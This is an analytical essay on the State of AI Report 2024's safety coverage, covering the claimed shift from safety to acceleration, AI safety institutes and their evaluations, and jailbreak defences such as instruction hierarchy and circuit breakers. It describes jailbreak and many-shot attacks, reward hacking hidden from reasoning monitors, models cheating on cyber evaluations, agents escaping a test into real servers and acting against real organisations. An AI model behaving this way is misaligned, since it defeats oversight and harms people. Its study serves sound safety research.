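# The State of AI Report 2024 on AI safety: the claimed shift to acceleration, the safety institutes, jailbreak research and SB 1047

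## The report and its claim that AI companies turned from safety to acceleration

The State of AI Report is a free, yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence by Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. The seventh edition came out on 10 October 2024. Benaich wrote it with Alex Chalmers, a colleague at Air Street who had earlier advised technology companies and investors on policy. It has more than 200 slides, in sections on research, industry, politics, safety and predictions.

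Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report*, declare on slide 208 that they invest in or advise some of the companies whose work they cite, and refer readers to Air Street's website for the names. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an outside summary of the following year's edition, calls the conflicts of interest "unspecified". A fund that owns shares in AI start-ups gains when alarm about AI fades, so a claim that alarm has faded deserves checking.

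Benaich and Hogarth (2022) gave safety its own section for the first time in *State of AI Report 2022*. They forecast that more than $100 million would go to organisations working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) within a year. In *State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) wrote that safety was no longer "the unloved cousin of the AI research world" and had taken centre stage. Ian Hogarth did not help write that edition because he was on secondment as chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK's AI safety institute. A year later, the 2024 report said that the industry had moved on from safety.

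### What the 2024 edition claimed

The claim appears in several places, and the wording shifts. In the executive summary on slide 8, Benaich and Chalmers describe a "vibe-shift from safety to acceleration" among companies that had "previously warned us about the pending extinction of humanity" and now needed business customers and app users. They titled slide 175 "Safetyism to accelerationism: a major vibe shift has occurred". Under the title they contrast the congressional hearings and world tours of the year before with the rush to get products to consumers, and boil the contrast down to two captions: "2023: AI is dangerous" and "2024: Plz use my app". On slide 176 they date the start of an "existential risk backlash" to a fight over the leadership of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. (Existential risk, here, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.)

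In the launch post for the *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) wrote that discussion of existential risk "has cooled off", especially after the "abortive coup" at OpenAI. In the firm's newsletter, Air Street Press (2024) wrote that the topic had moved from the fringes to the centre in 2023 but had since "taken a back seat" as companies tried to make money.

These are separate claims. Companies might talk less about extinction because they are busy selling, and the public might talk less about it for other reasons. A company can also ship a new app every month without believing in accelerationism, the view that AI progress should go as fast as possible. The contrast on slide 175 concerns only what companies do, and even that contrast is weak, since they were selling in 2023 too. Benaich recalls in the launch post that the previous edition had asked whether users would stay once the novelty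 and the trial subscription ran out.

### The removal of Sam Altman

Almost all the detail behind the claim is on slide 176. A non-profit organisation controlled OpenAI, and on 17 November 2023 its directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. After employees rebelled and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, intervened, Altman returned and new directors took over the board. Benaich and Chalmers concede that the full circumstances remain unknown, and report that Altman's critics spoke of a culture of secrecy and of disagreements about safety.

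Jan Leike, who had worked on "superalignment", OpenAI's research on controlling systems more capable than people, then left for its rival Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross, formerly an AI lead at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI engineer. More people left shortly after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. They included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Reports were circulating at the time that OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control and give Altman shares.

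Benaich and Chalmers write that "one side clearly emerged on top". That fairly describes who won, but it is at most suggestive evidence of a backlash against talk of extinction. If the directors acted mainly over secrecy, Altman's return shows how much power a company's staff and largest backer have over its board, but very little about anyone's opinion of existential risk. Benaich and Chalmers give no safety motive for the departures of Murati, McGrew or Zoph. Leike and Sutskever are better examples, though both moved to companies that advertise their concern for safety.

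The same facts support a stronger argument, which the slide leaves implicit. OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to raise an alarm from inside, and a company without them will probably sound calmer whatever its managers believe. But that argument covers only one company. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the same month as the boardroom fight, and promised to cooperate on AI safety, so a backlash that began then took a while to reach them.

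None of the slides making the claim includes a measure of the debate. A monthly count of news stories about AI and extinction would test whether the discourse cooled, and comparing what the companies told legislators in 2023 and 2024 would test whether their message changed. Benaich and Chalmers offer neither and rely on readers having noticed the same shift.

Other people also had the impression that talk of AI danger had died down. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year hostile to what it calls "AI panic", describes the panic as peaking and then falling. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast page of 24 March 2026, introduces the researcher Nate Soares as someone who kept worrying after everybody else "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The impression is somewhat more credible because people who disagree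 about the danger share it, but that does not confirm it.

Public feeling may have differed from this shift. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault write that optimism about AI rose worldwide in 2025, but so did nervousness. People are nervous about jobs, fraud and many other things besides extinction, so this does not refute the vibe shift, but it is a reason not to treat a quieter debate as a sign of a calmer public.

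### The authors' explanation, and the objections to it

Air Street Press later published *Vibe shifts*, which makes a fuller and better argument than the slides. Its full title includes the question of whether AI is still an existential risk. The podcast directory Podm8 dates the audio version to 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, which fits the text's reference to an "incoming administration".

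According to the essay, the 2024 edition had the longest section on safety research in the deck's history, yet the debate around safety seemed much less heated than the year before. Its example of the change is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned Congress about biological risk in 2023 and wrote a 15,000-word techno-optimist manifesto in 2024. A person can consistently believe both that AI might cure diseases and that it might help someone spread a disease. The essay then gives four reasons for the change.

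One point in Air Street's essay is that safety advocates had won a good deal. The essay suggests that anyone who did not want to bomb data centres should have been reasonably happy. Governments took the subject seriously. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their strongest models to the British or American safety institute for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release. The companies now published a lot of safety research, and Air Street thought much of it "isn't that scary", because many of the eye-catching attacks worked only under contrived conditions.

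Little of this was binding, however. On slide 177, Benaich and Chalmers had themselves called the international summit process "high-level and non-binding", and on slide 178 they noted that testing would depend on the goodwill of industry. Air Street Press had observed that a president could revoke the American executive order on AI "at the stroke of a pen". The best-known demand of 2023 was instead for a pause in AI development. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for one, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalls, but the companies kept going. Whether the institutions and attention that advocates had obtained should have satisfied them depends on how dangerous one thinks the next few models will be, and people disagree about that.

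The next reason is that the feared capabilities had not appeared. The Air Street Press essay invokes Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. It argues that biological risk from AI was still more hypothetical than real, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were too brittle for sophisticated crime, and that deepfakes had not caused the predicted collapse of elections.

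This was a reasonable reading of early 2025, and people who had predicted disaster by then ought to have lost some credibility. But by the same law, people underestimate the long term, so a quiet couple of years should reassure nobody about the years after them. The reassurance about agents lasted about eighteen months. Two editions after the 2024 report, the launch text for *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) introduced the safety section with the words "agents have attacked real systems", after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

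The third reason, and the one closest to the original slides, is money. Companies have to earn revenue eventually, and regulation that hurts them is unwelcome when they are raising funds on an unproven business model, even if it hurts their competitors too. Air Street Press thinks that seeing fears of extinction turn into a proposed California law, SB 1047, "likely made companies sit up and rethink". The essay also cites the companies' response to the bill as evidence against a popular cynical theory, that they had talked up extinction to obtain rules that would crush smaller and open-source rivals. If that had been their aim, they should have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. This is a good argument against the theory that companies planned to capture regulation, but a weaker one against the milder suspicion that frightening talk makes a product sound powerful.

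The events of 2026 are hard to explain, though, if commercial pressure keeps companies quiet. Benaich puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. In those same months, leaders of both companies began talking in public about slowing down. Perhaps the need for revenue had kept them quiet, and companies speak more freely once the money is coming in. But that version of the theory predicts that warnings return with success, which is a long way from a shift "from safety to acceleration". The joke on slide 175 depends on "AI is dangerous" and "Plz use my app" being rival messages, but the companies have since sent both at once.

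The last factor is politics. Air Street Press argues that technology companies rushed to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return to the White House grew likelier. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and it was a bad time "to appear opposed to faster American technological progress". Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use, and OpenAI and Anthropic partnered with defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir.

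The election fits poorly as a cause of the shift, because Benaich and Chalmers had announced the shift before the vote and traced its beginning to November 2023, a full year earlier. Anticipation of the result can explain some of that gap, and the essay does speak of likelihood, but anticipation could also explain many different dates. Later events provide mixed evidence. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that acknowledges "new national security considerations" from advanced AI while refusing to burden the industry with regulation. It set up a government review of AI systems, voluntary for developers and limited to 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May, citing the American lead over China. The political pressure that Air Street described was therefore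 real and persisted, but the companies' leaders still started calling for a slower pace under the same president.

### From testable behaviour to slowing down

*State of AI Report 2025*, published on 9 October 2025, focuses less on moods. Looking back on its safety section, Benaich (2025) gives it the heading "Safety turns toward behavior we can test". The section covers questions that experiments can answer: whether a model can hide an unwanted action, whether people can monitor its reasoning, and whether an outsider can manipulate an agent through the tools it uses. In one study it covers, reading a model's written reasoning helped researchers catch reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what it was meant to measure. However, training the model against that monitor could teach it to conceal the hacking. Such work can be alarming or reassuring,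 but it doesn't require anyone to take a position on extinction, which may partly explain why the larger argument seemed to have gone away.

Calls to slow AI development returned in July 2026. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and other chief scientists and co-founders, had signed a statement to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get developed, in one country or in many. This is a milder request than the pause proposed in 2023, but it came from employees of the companies that had reportedly turned from safety to acceleration.

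According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the expected intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

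According to the AI Daily Brief, critics called the statement a bid for regulatory capture, virtue signalling, or naive about China, and complained that its signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The reply to that last complaint is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others and may not make anyone safer, so it can sincerely want a general slowdown while refusing to go first. But a company that wants no slowdown can make the same argument, so the argument doesn't show whether the signatories are sincere. When Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that it was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that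 Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Lobbying and conduct are two places to look for a difference between what AI companies say and what they intend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions able to slow development when needed. The same entry advises OpenAI to bring its public-policy positions into line with its stated safety commitments, which suggests that the graders saw a gap. As for conduct, Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its own pace by September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

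The 2026 edition appeared on 8 October, during these events, and its tone is very different from "Plz use my app". One section of Benaich's launch text is headed "Frontier labs are debating how to slow down". OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after the breach, and Anthropic had paused or rolled back selected research. The two companies' measures differed in scope and in the conditions for restarting. Benaich writes that industry leaders were asking for ways to slow the industry but disagreed about outside evaluation and how much discretion each company should keep. In Benaich's account, they had not settled who could order a halt, on what terms work might resume, or how outsiders would check that a company had really stopped. The launch text does not mention the vibe shift of two years earlier. The yearly scorecard grades predictions, and the 2024 report had presented the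 shift as an observation.

In the launch text, Benaich also writes that superintelligence has gone "from a meme in AI circles into a White House executive order". He is almost certainly referring to the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, nine days before the edition came out. The order's purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The industry uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a reader could otherwise take Benaich's line to mean that the US government had adopted a policy on such systems.

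*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". Six technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, put their names next to Trump's on a page he posted online. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes an accord with them that is separate from the order. Days later Trump announced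 a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton to coordinate Washington's AI efforts, according to *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026).

The order is therefore almost worthless as evidence that Washington had come to worry about superintelligence. Benaich gives a much better example in the same section, which argues that governments are taking control of who may use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In June 2026 a US export directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending both for everyone, and restored access on 1 July.

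## The AI safety institutes: what the report said and what they became

In 2023, governments began hiring people to examine frontier models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the UK announced that it would replace its Frontier AI Taskforce, then led by Ian Hogarth, with an AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first in the world. Benaich and Chalmers list its three functions on slide 178: evaluating advanced models before deployment, building the state's expertise through research, and coordinating with international partners.

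The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Japan and Canada followed, and Benaich and Chalmers describe all three as "smaller efforts" than the British one. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. By May, AISI had also partnered with the Canadian institute and announced an office in San Francisco.

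That spring AISI also released its testing software, Inspect, for free. A researcher supplies the tasks, and Inspect runs a model through them, lets it use tools or converse over several turns, and can have another model grade the answers. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and, the next year, tools for sandboxing, or confining an AI agent to a sealed environment while it works. Anyone can use Inspect, including a company that would not give a government access to an unreleased model.

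### Money, staff and legal power

The UK's AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The American institute started with a budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, put its funding at the same $10 million a year in November 2026. That was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. The US spends far less than the UK on examining the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even though these companies are based in the US and the UK has no comparable industry.

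Neither institute had the legal power to block a model. The American one lacked regulatory authority. AISI is a research organisation within a government department and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that the British and European institutes had "established direct oversight and review" of frontier models, which overstates the British case because AISI could review only what companies chose to show it.

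### What access meant in practice

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then carried out its first joint evaluation with the British institute, testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two later tested OpenAI's o1. AISI's published tests that year covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act as an agent, and how well a model's safeguards worked.

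The institutes ran these tests before deployment, but the public read about them only after release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes reported on it on 19 November. A bad result could still have led a company to fix a problem quietly or postpone a launch. But the company made that decision, and outsiders could not tell whether the testers had changed anything.

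The company also chose the release date, and so in effect how long the testers had, which can affect what they find. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A test with too little time or computing can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 specifies a testing period of up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

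### Standards or evaluations

Benaich and Chalmers raise their main doubt about AISI in the last bullet of slide 178. They report a debate over whether the institute should focus on setting standards, which it was "well setup to do", or on evaluations, where it would rely more on industry's goodwill.

The main argument for standards is that a few dozen researchers can't examine every model, but they can describe how to examine one competently, and companies, auditors and foreign governments can all use that description. The researchers don't need anyone's permission to write a standard, but unless a law makes it compulsory, companies can choose not to follow it. An institute that publishes voluntary standards therefore needs the industry's goodwill just as much as one that runs tests, but at a later stage.

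Another objection to putting standards first is that in 2024 nobody knew how to test these models well. Much of what AISI has since learned about testing came from doing it. In July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A standard written two years earlier would probably not have included a check for that.

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need their own tests because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in governments believing this, but it is true. Its example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed with the American institute and keeps out of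 circulation. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions accurately, and the best model answered about 67% accurately. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. The partnership began in February 2025 and released DualChem, its first benchmark, in October 2026, which is slow compared with the pace of the companies whose models it tests.

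Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download them. The American institute's recent public assessments include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. If access is the main limit on testing, governments will learn most about the models that are easiest to obtain, which may not be the most dangerous.

Benaich and Chalmers were right that evaluations would depend on goodwill, but the choice they describe was less sharp than it looked. In October 2026, after nearly three years of evaluations, AISI set out its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them, which is close to standard-setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) repeats the complaint about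 dependence, arguing that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because governments also run tests, but they can test closed models only when the company agrees.

### Two new names for the American institute

The Republican platform that threatened Biden's executive order did not mention the institute, as Benaich and Chalmers observed on slide 180, and the institute survived. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename it and a draft press release that left its responsibilities largely unchanged. By June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point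 of contact within the government. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, and added "we're not going to regulate it".

After Trump's order of September 2026 on the term "super intelligence", the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate still includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also includes checking foreign systems for back doors and covert influence. CAISSI's international work now has a purpose that was not advertised at Bletchley, which is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"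 by foreign governments.

The larger problem is the centre's unstable leadership. According to the AP investigation, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

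The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. About two weeks later, on 24 November, CAISSI released NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "Uplift" is how much a model helps someone beyond what they already know. The centre was therefore still publishing some work, but advice on how to test models is a poor substitute for telling the public how a particular model performed.

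Under the June order, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), while CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new reviews might build on the centre's existing work. Also in June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

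When the government did restrict a frontier model, it used export controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the 12 June directive against the two models followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the restrictions ended after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the government wider early access. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

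"Approve" is an odd word to use when testing in the US is voluntary. CAISI still can't stop a release, but every American developer now knows that the Commerce Department can make a released model unusable overnight. Developers' cooperation under those conditions is weaker evidence that voluntary testing works, although it may well produce better access.

### The British institute and its hardest test

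The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the initials. Its stated purpose is still to give governments scientific knowledge of the dangers of advanced AI. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. It deepened its partnership with Google DeepMind that month and added one with Microsoft in May 2026. It also funds research through the Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects to support.

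Repeated testing lets AISI measure trends. For example, it tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend too.

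Testing itself has also become dangerous. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and it tightened the security of its tests. AISI deserves credit for publishing this. In 2024 the worry was that companies would not give government evaluators access to their models, and hardly anyone was asking whether the evaluators could contain the models they tested.

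On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted vulnerabilities in a sequence for the model to work through. The new range, Zero Energy, had no planted way in, so the model had to find its own route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had been through a security review. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

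GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

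The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face the safeguards, and a well-run company would have defenders. But these conditions don't explain why the newer models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, provided that Sol had the same head start. The result is strong evidence of a jump in capability within one company's models, but much weaker evidence about how a real attack would go.

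It also shows what a government gains from a developer's cooperation. Without it, testers would find it very hard to run a closed model with its safeguards off, and a test of the public version alone might have measured the safeguards rather than the model's underlying capabilities. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when the results came out, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been in 2024.

### Critical infrastructure

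*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Benaich and Chalmers had covered this subject on slide 179, under a title about governments rushing to "patch gaps in critical national infrastructure". Their main example is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop a "gatekeeper", an advanced AI system that would understand and reduce the risks from other AI agents in areas such as energy, healthcare and telecoms. They also list a reported plan for a British laboratory on hostile uses of AI, test facilities at the US Department of Energy, and American work on vulnerabilities in government networks. "Rush" and "patch" overstate these efforts. The gatekeeper was a research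 goal, and it could protect a power station only after somebody had built it and an operator trusted it enough to install it. The more immediate British work has been more modest. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have published advice on how defenders can use frontier models, and in July 2026 AISI's engineers described using such models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

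### The summits after Bletchley

The *State of AI Report 2023* predicted limited progress on global AI governance "beyond high-level voluntary commitments", and Benaich and Chalmers marked the prediction correct on slide 10. At Bletchley, the US, UK, EU, China and others promised to cooperate on identifying safety problems and to introduce risk-based policies. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to develop governance frameworks that would work together. The list for Seoul on slide 177 does not include China, so by Benaich and Chalmers' account a narrower group made the more specific promise.

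The most useful observation on the slide was that France wanted to move the discussion away from safety and was calling its event the "AI Action Summit". When the Paris summit took place in February 2025, the American institute was not invited along. Britain and the United States, which had founded the first safety institutes, both declined to sign the closing declaration, even though it was non-binding. India hosted the next summit a year later as the "AI Impact Summit".

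The prediction has therefore held up well past the twelve months it covered, although it was fairly safe to predict that a large group of governments would avoid binding themselves. The institutes have continued to cooperate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the British and American bodies, published points of agreement and open questions on evaluation before the Indian summit, and met again in Seoul in July 2026. Smaller agreements also became more common. AISI made one with Australia's new institute in May 2026, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June, and in July the British and American institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. Benaich and Chalmers had wondered whether "more motivated governments" could preserve the momentum of Bletchley, and a few have, mostly by sharing methods and test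 results in groups of two or three.

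## Jailbreak defences and alignment research: what the report covered and how it has held up

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In the executive summary on slide 8, Benaich and Chalmers write that "Every proposed jailbreaking 'fix' has failed". They describe three fixes on slide 181 and report on slide 182 that a community of red teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) had beaten them. The only breach they describe in any detail is that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which took a matter of hours.

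### The three fixes

GPT-4o mini used OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. A chatbot reads text from the developer who built the app, the person typing, and any web pages or files it opens. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argue that models often gave all this text the same priority, so a stranger could override the developer. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything from a web page or tool. Then they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it was consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a customer could ask a car salesman bot to speak Spanish, but couldn't order it to sell a car for $1. When instructions conflicted, the model mostly learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

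The trained model did better on all the main safety tests, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. But it also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, so OpenAI should not have been surprised by the quick breach of GPT-4o mini.

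Jailbreaks are also a slightly unfair test of the hierarchy, because a jailbreak often doesn't contradict anything the developer has told the model. The hierarchy is better suited to stopping, say, a hostile email from taking over an assistant that reads the inbox. That problem remains unsolved too. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the weakness as "documented across nearly every deployment surface" and proposes a hierarchy with five levels.

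Anthropic's fix targeted many-shot jailbreaking, an attack on models that accept very long inputs. The attack succeeded up to 75% of the time for some kinds of request, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*. Training the model to refuse only delayed the attack. The "Cautionary Warning Defense", which puts warning text before and after the user's input, worked much better, cutting the success rate from 61% to 2%, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*. A patient attacker could still succeed occasionally, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* calls the problem "not trivial to deal with". But Benaich and Chalmers cite no specific case in which this defence failed against the attack it was designed to stop.

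The most ambitious of the three came from Gray Swan AI, a safety company. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out that refusal training leaves a model's ability to produce harmful content intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can use all of it. Circuit breakers interfere with that ability directly by changing the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

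Write h(x) for the original model's representation of a text x, and h′(x) for the representation in the model under training. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

L₁ = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))), for harmful texts

L₂ = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖, for harmless texts

L = c₁L₁ + c₂L₂

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing L₁ therefore turns the representation of harmful content away from its original direction until the two are at right angles, where the maximum with zero keeps L₁ from falling further. L₂ is the distance between the old and new representations of harmless content, and keeping it small preserves the model's ordinary abilities. At step t of T, the weights are c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training begins with nearly all the weight on L₁ and ends with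 equal weight on L₁ and L₂. When the resulting model starts to write something harmful, it tends to refuse or produce gibberish.

Zou and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, averaging over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. Their method reduced the rate from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B, while scores on a general conversation benchmark barely changed. An older method, training a Mistral model against known attacks, reduced compliance only to 31.7%, and that model scored far worse on the same benchmark.

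A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the circuit-breaker models, using a type of attack that had succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama in the original tests. Zou and colleagues had called this type of attack "unrealistically strong" because the attacker needs access to the model's internals. But both models are open-weight, so anyone who downloads them has that access.

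### Broken by someone, or no protection at all

It is easy to show that somebody can get past a defence, but showing that the defence protects nobody requires measuring how many attackers it stops or how much harder it makes their attacks.

In May 2024 AISI published such measurements for four public models. With basic attacks, it got every model to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. Without an attack, most of the models seldom complied, although one answered as many as 28% of the questions in a private set. Refusal training therefore stopped hardly anyone who used even a basic attack, and Benaich and Chalmers were right to be alarmed by this. But AISI kept the models anonymous, so we can't tell from its results whether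 any of the fixes on slide 181 helped.

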